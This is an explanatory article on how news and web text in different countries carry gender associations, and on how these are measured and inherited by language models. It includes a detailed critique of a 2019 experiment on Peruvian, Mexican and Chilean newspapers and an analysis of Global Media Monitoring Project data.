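# Gender stereotypes in different countries' news and web text, and how language models inherit them

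## How text carries gender associations and how they are measured

News articles and web pages associate women and men with different jobs, traits and family duties, and how strongly they do so seems to vary between countries. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic writing tools, learn from large amounts of such text. If a model learns from one country's newspapers and people in another country use it, which country's associations does it reproduce?

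According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), authors in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text, which skews what models produce toward those authors' topics and perspectives. The problem also occurs between countries that share a language. For *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), researchers in Chile and France built multiple-choice questions about the popular and social culture of Latin American countries, and found that language models performed better on the culture of Spain. *BERTIN* (2022), a model trained on Spanish-language web pages, tended to produce Spain's word for "drive" rather than its Latin American counterparts. When its developers had it fill gaps in sentences, it also placed women at "home" or in "the bed" and men in the "streets"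 and the "city". One country's vocabulary can therefore reach users in another through a model, but it is harder to establish whether gender associations do too.

A gender association in text is a statistical tendency of words for women or for men to occur in the same contexts as other words, such as those for jobs or family. A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief that women or men typically have certain traits or roles. An association is evidence of a stereotype but does not prove it, because a newspaper that often puts "she" near "nurse" may simply be reporting on hospitals where most nurses are women.

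### From a corpus to a word embedding

Measurement starts with a corpus, a collection of texts that researchers use to measure language or train a model, such as ten years of one newspaper or a copy of Wikipedia. Words that appear near similar words tend to have similar meanings, so researchers can learn about a word by counting its neighbors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this by counting the words that appear within a few words of each occurrence of a given word. In Wikipedia text, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" twice. Near "digital", "pie" appears 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. These counts give each word a row of numbers, called a vector, which can also be pictured as an arrow in space.

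Two words with similar company have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity puts a number on this. For two vectors $v$ and $w$ it is

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top line multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything because they have large counts.

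A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word and is learned from the words that occur near it. (Researchers also use the term for the whole set of such vectors.) Modern embeddings don't require the giant table of counts. The program word2vec starts by giving every word random numbers. As it goes through the corpus, it moves each word's vector slightly toward the vectors of its actual neighbours and away from those of words picked at random. A few hundred numbers per word are enough, though no single number has a readable meaning.

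The best-known example of gender associations in an embedding comes from news. Google researchers trained word2vec on Google News articles and released vectors of 300 numbers each for 3 million words and phrases. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations by their position on a line from "he" to "she" in this embedding. The occupations at the "she" end included homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, while those at the "he" end included maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. The researchers remarked that one might have hoped for little gender bias in the embedding, since professional journalists wrote many of the articles. The paper's title refers to an analogy found by subtracting vectors. "Man" minus "woman" is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer"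 minus "homemaker".

Counting word pairs would have missed this association. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and omit what is expected, so "male nurse" appears several times more often than "female nurse", and a simple count would wrongly suggest that nursing is a man's job. The embedding avoids this problem, at least here, because it compares all the words that appear near "nurse" with all the words that appear near words for women.

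To test whether these associations matched stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten people judge each occupation. The judgments correlated with the occupations' positions on the he–she line at 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 150 analogies that the embedding generated, 29 were considered stereotyped by at least half the raters. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately chose only raters living in the United States because, they reasoned, culture heavily influences stereotypes. Their result therefore ties English-language news to American stereotypes, and the experiment does not distinguish one country's newspapers from another's.

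Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, which an embedding of this kind does not do. Given "So long and thanks for", a language model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "wasn't". It generates text by choosing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word across billions of words of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Developers then train it further on instructions with good answers, pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and problems with checkable solutions.

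A language model can pick up gender associations as it learns to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". If this sequence is common in the training text, the model may come to link professors with men. Language models also contain embeddings, but today's models compute a new vector each time a word appears, while word2vec stores one fixed vector per word. Fixed vectors are still useful for measuring gender associations in a corpus. To study those associations in a modern model, researchers often examine the text it generates instead.

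### Scoring an association with WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures how much closer one set of words is to male words than to female words, compared with another set. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016). They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, for example, women's names with family words. WEAT uses cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time.

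The test needs four lists. Let $X$ be career words, $Y$ family words, $A$ male words and $B$ female words. The score of a single word $w$ is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two lists of interest and divides by the spread (the standard deviation) of all the single-word scores:

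$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1), and they are the only words on the male and female lists. The career words are "office" and "salary", and the family words are "home" and "wedding". The vector for "office" is (24, 7), which has length 25, so its cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 with "he" and 7/25 = 0.28 with "she". Its score is the difference, 0.68. The other words are scored the same way.

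| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| salary | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| home | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| wedding | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The career words average 0.44 and the family words −0.10, a difference of 0.54. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.33. Dividing the unrounded difference by the unrounded standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.65, on a scale from −2 to 2.

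A positive score means that the career words lean further toward the male words than the family words do, and a negative score means the reverse. Zero means that the two lists lean equally, but not necessarily that they are neutral, because every word on both lists could lean male. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, use a simpler measure for single words, which they tried out on the Google News embedding before turning to online forums. They average the male words into one vector and the female words into another, then subtract a word's similarity to the female vector from its similarity to the male vector. A positive result means that the word leans male, a negative result means that it leans female, and zero means that it is equally close to both.

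A high effect size from four words could be luck. Caliskan and colleagues test for this by pooling the words of $X$ and $Y$, splitting the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and counting how often a split scores at least as high as the real one. Four words allow only six splits, so even the highest possible score would turn up by chance one time in six. With eight words on each list, as in their career and family test, there are 12,870 splits, so a top score is hard to attribute to chance.

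Caliskan and colleagues tested an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text and found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of men with career and women with family, and 1.24 for men with science and women with the arts. The Google News embedding also gave large, statistically significant effects. Human subjects had scored 0.72 on the career and family version of the psychological test, but the higher score for web text doesn't show that it is more biased than people. Caliskan and colleagues warn against interpreting the two kinds of number in the same way, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

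Dividing by the spread causes another problem when comparing countries. If all four scores in the table were a tenth of their size, the effect size would still be 1.65. It measures how cleanly the two lists separate, regardless of the distance between them, so a newspaper with faint but consistent associations can have the same effect size as one with strong associations.

Gender association scores for occupation words are hard to interpret as measures of stereotypes, because they also reflect who does each job. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words in the web embedding with the percentage of women among American workers in each job, and found a correlation of 0.90. Much of what the embedding captured was therefore an accurate picture of the US labour market. If "engineer" leans male more strongly in one country's newspapers than in another's, the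 countries may differ in what people believe about women, in how many women work as engineers, or both.

### Frequency, roles and surrounding words

WEAT also captures only part of how a corpus treats women. Journalists can differ in how often they mention women, whether they present them as ministers and experts or as victims and wives, and whether they describe them in different words than men. A newspaper that gives women one story in ten, always about a politician, would do badly on frequency but well on roles.

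A computer can count names and pronouns to measure how often women appear in a text. Identifying their roles takes human readers, or software that works out who does what in a sentence. Word embeddings reflect which words appear near each other, and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares them using cosine similarity. Because cosine similarity doesn't account for word frequency, a WEAT score can in principle stay the same even if women almost disappear from the text.

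Text can associate a group with an idea without stating the link. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a finding by Wagner and colleagues that Wikipedia articles about women more often emphasise their gender, their husbands and their husbands' jobs. Newspapers can create similar associations for groups not defined by gender, such as foreigners. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) looked up the 20 nearest neighbours of "foreigners" in an embedding of South African newspaper articles. They found words to do with violence, xenophobia, citizenship and legality, but not "travel", "food" or "exotic", a pattern that can appear even if no journalist wrote that foreigners are a threat.

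Grammatical gender also complicates comparisons between languages. Languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish and German, sort all nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine, and articles and adjectives change to match. Spanish, for example, has *enfermero* for a male nurse and *enfermera* for a female one. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* that each form is associated with male or female words because of grammatical agreement, which is not a stereotype. If researchers apply a score that works for the English word "nurse" to Spanish, the result therefore mixes grammar with belief, and they have to measure the grammatical part before they can subtract it.

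Even the word lists have to change in translation. In *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) adapted the lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues to the Wikipedias of nine languages. They had to drop six of the ten word pairs that defined gender, including "she" and "he" because German *sie* can also mean "they" or "you". They cut the occupations from 327 to 32, partly to keep translation manageable, and removed "bartender" because some countries do not allow the profession. Scores in two languages therefore rest on lists that match only roughly. Countries that share a language are better suited to comparison because the same lists can be used for each.

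### From a country's text to another country's reader

For a model to give readers in one country another country's picture of women and men, four things have to be true.

1. Countries' texts differ. The newspapers or web pages of one country associate women and men with certain jobs, traits or family roles more strongly than those of another. Showing this takes the same kind of writing from each country.
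2. A model learns the difference. If two models of the same design learn from two countries' texts, they should end up with different gender associations. A model that learns from many countries at once might blend them, or follow whichever country supplied the most text.
3. The model carries the difference elsewhere. A gender association learned from one country's text appears when the model handles another country's text. The name for this is transferred social bias.
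4. The difference is social and not stylistic. Writing style here means differences in topic mix, names, fixed phrases, grammar and genre, any of which can change a bias score without any difference in beliefs about gender. A newspaper with a thick section on men's football will put "he" near "captain" whatever its readers think of women.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false, and few studies test more than one or two of them. Direct comparisons of several countries' news are rare. Much of the evidence comes from tweets, web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, which differ from journalism in subject and style, so a gap between two countries' tweets may not exist between their newspapers. The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. Florez (2019) studied newspapers from several countries in *On the Unintended Social Bias of Training Language Generation Models*, but left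 open whether his result came from writing style or from transferred social bias.

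## A text generator trained on newspapers from Peru, Mexico and Chile

Florez presented this experiment in 2019 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, while working in conversational AI research at the American bank Capital One. Most of his short paper is about a method for reducing gender bias in text generators, but he also looked for social bias transferred between the newspapers of different countries. His models are long out of date, but few experiments use newspapers from several countries, so this section covers his in detail.

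He collected articles from the websites of three newspapers, one each in Chile, Peru and Mexico. To keep the comparison fair, he took at most 20,000 articles from each and limited the vocabulary to the 18,000 most common words. He trained on 60% of the articles (at most 12,000 per country) and kept 20% for adjusting the models and 20% for testing them. The paper does not name the newspapers or give the articles' dates or language, which was presumably Spanish.

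### Encoder, decoder and attention

His simplest model, the plain model, uses a design that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le presented in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the input one word at a time and compresses it into a vector of fixed length. The decoder starts from that vector and generates the output one word at a time, using the words it has already produced. Sutskever and colleagues trained theirs on 12 million sentence pairs to translate English into French.

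The encoder and the decoder are separate networks, so they can train on text from different countries. In the run that Florez labels Peru-Mexico, the encoder trained on Peruvian news and the decoder, as the label suggests, on Mexican news. The Mexico-Peru run swapped them. But an encoder and decoder learn from pairs of an input and the output that should follow from it, such as a sentence and its translation. A Peruvian article has no Mexican counterpart, and Florez does not explain how he matched the two countries' articles, so it is unclear what the decoder was learning to do with the Peruvian input.

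His next model adds attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing a whole sentence into one vector loses information, especially when the sentence is long. They kept a separate vector $h_j$ for each input word and, for each output word $i$, computed a weighted sum of them:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

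The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the program learns how to set them during training. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put most of the weight on "Area" while producing *zone*, then moved back through "Economic" and "European". On a standard scale of translation quality, models trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 17.8 without attention and 26.8 with it.

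### Bias amplification, from counts to vectors

Bias amplification is the amount by which a gender association is stronger in a model's output than in its training text. The measure that Florez adapted comes from research on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a program to label who is doing what in a picture. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, their bias score is

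$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of times the activity and the gender occur together. The bottom line adds up the counts for all genders, so the score is simply a share. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures, a score of 0.66. In new pictures, they were 84% of the people whom the program labelled as cooking. The bias had grown by 0.18. Across 212 activities the average growth was 0.05, and it was larger for activities that were already lopsided.

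A program can exaggerate the patterns in its training data. Zhao and colleagues point out that training for accuracy alone can lead a simple classifier to always choose the majority label. If two thirds of the cooks in the training pictures are women, "woman" is the best guess whenever a picture is unclear, so a program that always makes the best guess will label more than two thirds of cooks as women. A text generator that always picks the most likely next word, as Florez's did, can exaggerate in the same way.

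Zhao and colleagues state that the measure works only if the new pictures resemble the training pictures. Otherwise, a higher score might just mean that more women are cooking in the new pictures.

Florez replaced the counts with similarities between vectors. He probably intended this formula, in which $h$ is the vector that the model computes for a word:

$$b(\text{scientist},\text{man}) = \frac{h(\text{scientist}) \cdot h(\text{man})}{h(\text{scientist}) \cdot h(\text{man}) + h(\text{scientist}) \cdot h(\text{woman})}$$

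The dots stand for the same multiplication as in cosine similarity, and for vectors of length 1 the result is the cosine similarity itself. Suppose "scientist" has a similarity of 0.6 to "man" and 0.4 to "woman" in training, which gives it a score of 0.6. If the similarities in testing are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.7 and the amplification is +0.1.

The numerator of the paper's formula is instead the length of the vector for "scientist" times the length of the vector for "man". Those lengths don't show whether the two vectors point the same way. With the invented numbers above, the printed formula gives a score of 1 for both "man" and "woman", in training and in testing, and therefore no amplification. It gives the two words the same score whenever their vectors are equally long. This is apparently a misprint. It is also possible that the vertical bars, which normally mean length, were meant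 as "scaled to length 1". Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, designed the memory that Florez extended, and one of their formulas divides a vector by its length where his has only the bars. Reading the bars this way corrects the numerator but not the denominator, where they enclose a single number.

Even the repaired formula measures something different from the original. The original used shares of counts, which always lie between 0 and 1. Similarities can be negative, so a word with a similarity of 0.3 to "man" and −0.1 to "woman" would score 1.5. Zhao and colleagues also compared a program's output with the labels in its training data. Florez took both scores from the model's own vectors, so he seems to have compared the model's behaviour on test text with its behaviour on training text. An amplification of +0.25 in his table therefore doesn't mean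 that the model was 25 percentage points more biased than the newspapers. He also doesn't list the words he averaged over.

### The Fair Region

The third model contains the paper's main idea. It builds on a memory that Kaiser and colleagues designed to help a translation program retain things it had seen only once or twice, such as the German spelling of "Dostoevsky". The memory is a table stored alongside the network. Each row pairs a vector, called the key, with its correct answer, called the value. When the network produces a new vector, the program finds the most similar key and returns its value.

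Florez added a column for gender. "Actor" gets the label male, "actress" female and "scientist" no gender. His memory had 1,000 rows. The model then generates each word as follows:

1. The decoder produces a vector for the next position in the sentence.
2. The program finds the most similar keys among the male rows, and the same number among the female rows and among the rows with no gender. Together these keys are the Fair Region.
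3. It weights each key by its similarity to the decoder's vector, as in attention, and blends them into one vector.
4. From the blend it computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary and takes the most likely one.
5. During training, the error in that prediction changes the keys in the Fair Region and, through them, the rest of the network.

Without step 2, seven of the nine keys closest to the decoder's vector might be male, and training would mostly reinforce those. Step 2 makes the program take three of each. This is meant to keep the model from linking "president", for example, with men just because the newspaper printed so many sentences about male presidents.

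Even with equal numbers, the three male keys can get most of the weight in step 3 if they are much closer to the decoder's vector than the three female ones. Florez also does not describe how he labelled words by gender. His examples are in English, where "scientist" has no gender, but Spanish has *científico* and *científica*. If his articles were in Spanish, many words for people that he treats as neutral would have had to be male or female.

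### The results

Florez measured bias amplification for each model on the mixed news of all three countries and in the two cross-country runs.

| Model | All three countries | Peru-Mexico | Mexico-Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.21 |
| With attention | +0.25 | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| With Fair Region | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.15 |

The Fair Region model had the lowest amplification in every column and predicted text about as well as the attention model. Florez measured prediction with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the mixed news, the plain model scored 13.27, the attention model 10.73 and the Fair Region model 10.79. On Peruvian or Mexican news alone, the Fair Region model did slightly better than the attention model.

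It is less certain that balancing the genders caused the improvement in bias. Florez did not test a model that had the memory without the balancing, so some of the reduction may come from the memory. He also took the vectors for the plain and attention models from the decoder's output, but for the Fair Region model he used the blended vector from step 3, which contains equal numbers of male and female keys by design. That vector could look more balanced even if the model's text is not.

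He concluded from the cross-country columns that using news from different countries increased amplification in all three models, and the table clearly shows this. He also concluded that it "decreases the advantage of using a Fair Region", but whether that is right depends on how one measures the advantage.

| Reduction by the Fair Region | All three countries | Peru-Mexico | Mexico-Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
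| Compared with the attention model | 0.16 (64%) | 0.15 (47%) | 0.14 (48%) |
| Compared with the plain model | 0.09 (50%) | 0.08 (32%) | 0.06 (29%) |

Compared with the attention model, the Fair Region removes almost the same amount of amplification in every run. The percentage reduction falls because the starting amplification is higher. Compared with the plain model, the amount removed shrinks from 0.09 to 0.06 in the Mexico-Peru run, but the figures are rounded to two decimals and have no reported margin of error, so this is weak evidence.

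Switching from mixed news to Peru-Mexico news raises the scores of three rather different models by nearly the same amount: 0.07 for the plain model, 0.07 for the attention model and 0.08 for the Fair Region model. A social bias passed from the encoder to the decoder could cause this, but the numbers fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that something about the text shifts the scores of all models alike.

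### Other reasons for a higher score

The most obvious candidate is the mismatch between the texts. Florez repeats the condition that training and test data must be similar, and news from two countries doesn't meet it. If "scientist" appears mostly in health reporting in one newspaper and mostly in obituaries in the other, its vector and therefore its bias score can differ between the two without any bias carrying over.

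Research on image generation provides good evidence that a mismatch between training captions and prompts can produce a large part of the measured amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. Women were 25% of the engineers in its training pictures but only 10% of those it generated. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, but the captions of training pictures often do, particularly when the gender is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men. When the researchers looked only at training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, women were 10% of the engineers there too.

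Across 62 occupations, the average amplification was at first 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that mention gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like their prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was 0.68. These figures are for pictures, so they can't be carried over to Florez's models, which were trained on newspapers. But Florez changed the text far more than Seshadri and colleagues did, and he made no adjustment for the change.

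Whether a model amplifies bias can depend on the baseline. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations and compared its choice of pronouns with several baselines. The model amplified bias by 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", and by 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia, which was part of its training text. It reduced bias by 0.125 compared with US labour statistics.

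They also found a flaw in Zhao and colleagues' count-based measure that would matter for any corpus that mentions men much more than women. In one collection of photographs with about two and a half times as many men as women, 56% of the pictures with an oven showed a man, so the measure treats ovens as male, even though a woman in the collection was more likely than a man to appear with one. When the program labelled too few of the people near ovens as men, the measure recorded a decrease in bias.

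Florez's comparison also lacks a control. He reports no amplification figure for runs in which the encoder and decoder get news from the same country (Peru-Peru or Mexico-Mexico), which he would need to measure the effect of giving them news from different countries. He compares the cross-country runs only with runs on the mixed news, which also includes Chilean articles and most likely has more articles altogether, up to 36,000 for training.

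The amount of training data can itself affect how much a model amplifies bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted the colours of some photographs to create two artificial groups, which let them set the exact strength of the bias in the data. They trained image classifiers on between a tenth and all of the photographs. Above a certain size, more data meant less amplification, but the smallest sets also produced little of it. Amplification was much stronger early in training than later. Florez suggests that perplexity was worse on the single-country news because there was less of it. The amount of data could also explain his amplification scores, and nothing in his table rules this out.

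Chance may also explain some of the differences between Florez's runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two equally accurate models can end up with quite different biases. Wang and Russakovsky found that bias amplification often fluctuates greatly from one training run to the next, and they urge researchers to report a margin of error. Their own Wikipedia figure was 0.037, plus or minus 0.031. Florez gave no margin, and neither did 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed. His remark that training the encoder on Peruvian news generally amplified bias more than training it on Mexican news is based on a gap of only 0.02 to 0.04 between his Peru-Mexico and Mexico-Peru runs.

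The gap points the same way in all three models, which is some evidence against pure luck. But it isn't evidence about countries, because all three models used the same newspapers, and a peculiarity of one newspaper would affect every row of the table. Newspapers within one country can differ, so with only one per country, the results can't separate a difference between Peru and Mexico from a difference between two newsrooms. Chile's newspaper was used only in the mixed run, so the cross-country evidence covers only two newspapers.

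### Later work

A brief search found no replication or follow-up of the experiment, but later researchers have compared much larger models with their training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo, a model whose developers published all its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents from that text and counted how often words for women and for men appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. They then had the model continue neutral sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The model's output followed the gender imbalance in the training text and slightly amplified it.

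Thaler and colleagues counted words in the training text itself, so their study comes closer to the original meaning of bias amplification than Florez's vectors do. The mismatch problem remains to some degree, because their sentence openings are plainer than most sentences on the web.

Today's chatbots go through further stages of training after pretraining, and these also change their gender associations. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the language model OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender they left open. The odds that it made the worker a woman were 3.14 times as high after the final stage as they were straight after pretraining. The instruction examples from the first stage after pretraining contained only 7.7% more words referring to women than to men, too small a difference to explain the change.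 A gender association in a finished model may therefore have little to do with any country's newspapers, even if its training text included them.

Neither of these studies separates the training text by country. Research on Latin America has instead collected the stereotypes themselves. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, worked with local communities to gather stereotypes from 15 countries. *SESGO* (2025) used popular sayings to test models for Latin American prejudices in Spanish. Both could show whether a model reproduces a regional stereotype, but neither could trace it to a particular country's text.

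Florez later led the pretraining of Latam-GPT at Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Omar U. Florez*, a profile from the Peruvian university UCSP. Chile launched the model in February 2026 to counter the bias of a US-centred industry, AFP reports in *Latam-GPT* (2026). Its training data include local news stories, according to The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025).

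In 2019, Florez suggested that either the newspapers' writing style or transferred social bias could explain his cross-country scores. If bias was transferred, the encoder would have learned a stronger association from the Peruvian newspaper, for instance between men and science, and passed it on to a decoder that produces Mexican news. He reported amplification for only two of the four pairings of Peruvian and Mexican text, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations, and left a worldwide study to future work.

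## Women and men in the news of 94 countries

Florez had one newspaper per country. The Global Media Monitoring Project covers far more countries with a far simpler method. Volunteers count the women and men in one day's news. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports on the project's seventh round, in which teams in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories featuring 58,563 people on 6 May 2025. Women were 26% of the people in legacy media (newspapers, radio and television) and 29% of those on news websites. The legacy media figure was 17% in 1995, and most of the rise since then came before 2010.

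The project has run every five years since 1995, and over 80% of the world's countries have taken part at least once, according to WACC's *GMMP 2025*, a statement from the Christian communication association that publishes the results. The volunteers count people and the roles they appear in. They don't measure the gender associations between words that word embeddings capture, but a model trained on news learns from stories like these.

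### One day, many coders

The teams range from university researchers to media advocacy groups. Each team chose its own outlets, with a suggested minimum based on how many outlets the country has. For every story, they recorded the topic, the reporters and the people seen, heard or spoken about. For each person, they noted the sex, occupation and role in the story, such as expert or eyewitness. They also judged the story as a whole, including whether it clearly challenged a gender stereotype. Some teams answered only the key questions.

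To get world and regional figures, the project weights each country by its population, its number of media outlets and the reach of each type of media. It uses square roots to keep the largest countries from dominating the results, so a country with 100 times the population of another should count for about ten times as much.

A single day is a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The Catholic Church's cardinals, who are all men, were to begin electing a new pope on 7 May, and this was the major story in many countries on the monitoring day, especially in Latin America. The project files religion under "social and legal" news, where women's share fell from 32% in 2020 to 27% in 2025. The election may well be part of the reason, though the project also rearranged some of its topics between the two rounds.

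The country samples are often small too. Peru's has 523 people from legacy media. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on women's share would be about 4 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because a dozen of these people can come from one story.

Nobody knows how consistently the volunteers coded. The usual check is to have two people code the same story and compare the results, but Macharia and colleagues say this was not feasible at this scale. They relied instead on training, automatic checks and review by the country teams. Some strange numbers remain. In Romania, for example, women were 20% of the people in legacy media but 91% of those on news websites (80 of 88), which looks more like a data error than a real difference.

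### Regions and countries

The regional figures for legacy media depend a good deal on which question one asks.

| Region | Women among people in the news | Women among reporters | Stories that raise gender equality issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 40% | 49% | 34% |
| Pacific | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Europe | 27% | 45% | 5% |
| Latin America | 27% | 41% | 9% |
| Caribbean | 25% | 50% | 6% |
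| Africa | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| Asia | 19% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle East | 19% | 44% | 4% |

Women appear more in European news than in African or Asian news, but European news has half as many stories that raise the issue of gender equality. In the Caribbean, women report half the stories and make up a quarter of the people in them.

"North America" here seems to mean only the United States. Canada has a score in the project's overall index but no entry in its country tables, and the North American percentages match those for the United States. The region's 40% is therefore based on 269 people, 107 of them women.

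The same problem affects the most striking regional contrast in the report. In North America, 19% of stories clearly challenged gender stereotypes, compared with 1% in the Middle East and 3% worldwide. The American team's entry for this question covers only 38 stories, eight of which qualified. Teams also seem to have applied different standards. Finland's team found no such stories among 171 and Norway's found none among 177, while Zimbabwe's found 14 among 54. All seven stories recorded for Sierra Leone qualified, and Peru's entry contains only one story. Some teams may have answered the question only for stories where it seemed relevant, which is at least as likely as Zimbabwean journalists challenging stereotypes more often than Norwegian ones.

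A low score on this question means that few stories challenge stereotypes. The rest may reinforce stereotypes or have nothing to do with gender, like most reports on interest rates, so the Middle East's 1% doesn't mean that the other 99% of stories there contain stereotypes. Macharia and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are most prevalent in political and economic news, but they measured how rarely such stories challenge them.

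The share of women in the news can differ more between countries in one region than between most regions. Women were 37% of the people in Sweden's legacy media, 31% in Spain's and 18% in Italy's. Each of these samples had at least 600 people. Pakistan's share was 11%, the lowest among the larger samples.

The figures also depend on the kind of media. In Japan, women were 39% of the people on television but 15% of those in newspapers. In the United States, they were 24% of the people on television and 46% of those in newspapers. The newspaper figures are more relevant to what a language model might learn, since the model trains on text, and they put the gap between the two countries at 31 points instead of 7.

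In the three countries in Florez's experiment, women were 30% of the people in legacy news media in Peru and 32% in both Mexico and Chile. In newspapers alone, they were 31% in Peru, 32% in Mexico and 29% in Chile. These differences are well within the margin of error. The figures come from different years than Florez's data, and probably from different newspapers, so they can't show what caused his results, but they give no sign that women appear in the news much more in one of these countries than in another.

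### How topic mix changes the count

Women's share differs greatly by topic. Worldwide, women were 50% of the people in legacy stories about gender-based violence, 43% in stories about celebrities, arts and media, 36% in science and health, 25% in the economy, 22% in politics and 15% in sport. They were 11% in stories about team sports and 12% in stories about the war in the Middle East. A country's news will therefore include a smaller share of women if it covers a lot of football or a war.

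In Israel, women were 18% of the people in legacy media. More than half of all the people counted appeared in stories about crime and violence, a category that includes war, and only 11% of those people were women. In the rest of the Israeli news, women's share was 26%.

The project's country tables are detailed enough to work out the effect of topics for other countries. Here are the figures for Florez's three countries and the United States, with the number of people in brackets.

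| Topic | Peru | Mexico | Chile | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 32% (130) | 36% (221) | 29% (255) | 42% (52) |
| Economy | 39% (18) | 28% (146) | 33% (51) | 12% (33) |
| Science and health | 50% (10) | 30% (70) | 29% (28) | 45% (11) |
| Social and legal | 38% (93) | 28% (223) | 36% (120) | 27% (37) |
| Crime and violence | 25% (207) | 24% (238) | 29% (107) | 23% (40) |
| Celebrities, arts, media | 40% (25) | 47% (146) | 50% (56) | 80% (30) |
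| Sport | 4% (25) | 26% (50) | 4% (25) | 49% (51) |
| All topics, including some small ones | 30% (523) | 32% (1,111) | 32% (649) | 40% (269) |

In Peru, 40% of the people in the news were in stories about crime and violence, compared with 15% in the United States. In the American sample, 30% were in stories about sport and celebrities, compared with 10% in the Peruvian one. If American news had Peru's mix of topics but kept its own share of women within each topic, women's overall share would fall from 40% to 33%. The difference in topics on that day therefore accounts for about two thirds of the ten-point gap in women's share between the two countries.

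Most of the rest comes from differences within sport and celebrity stories. Half the people in American sports stories were women, compared with one in 25 in Peru. Without these two topics, women's share is 30% or 31% in all four countries.

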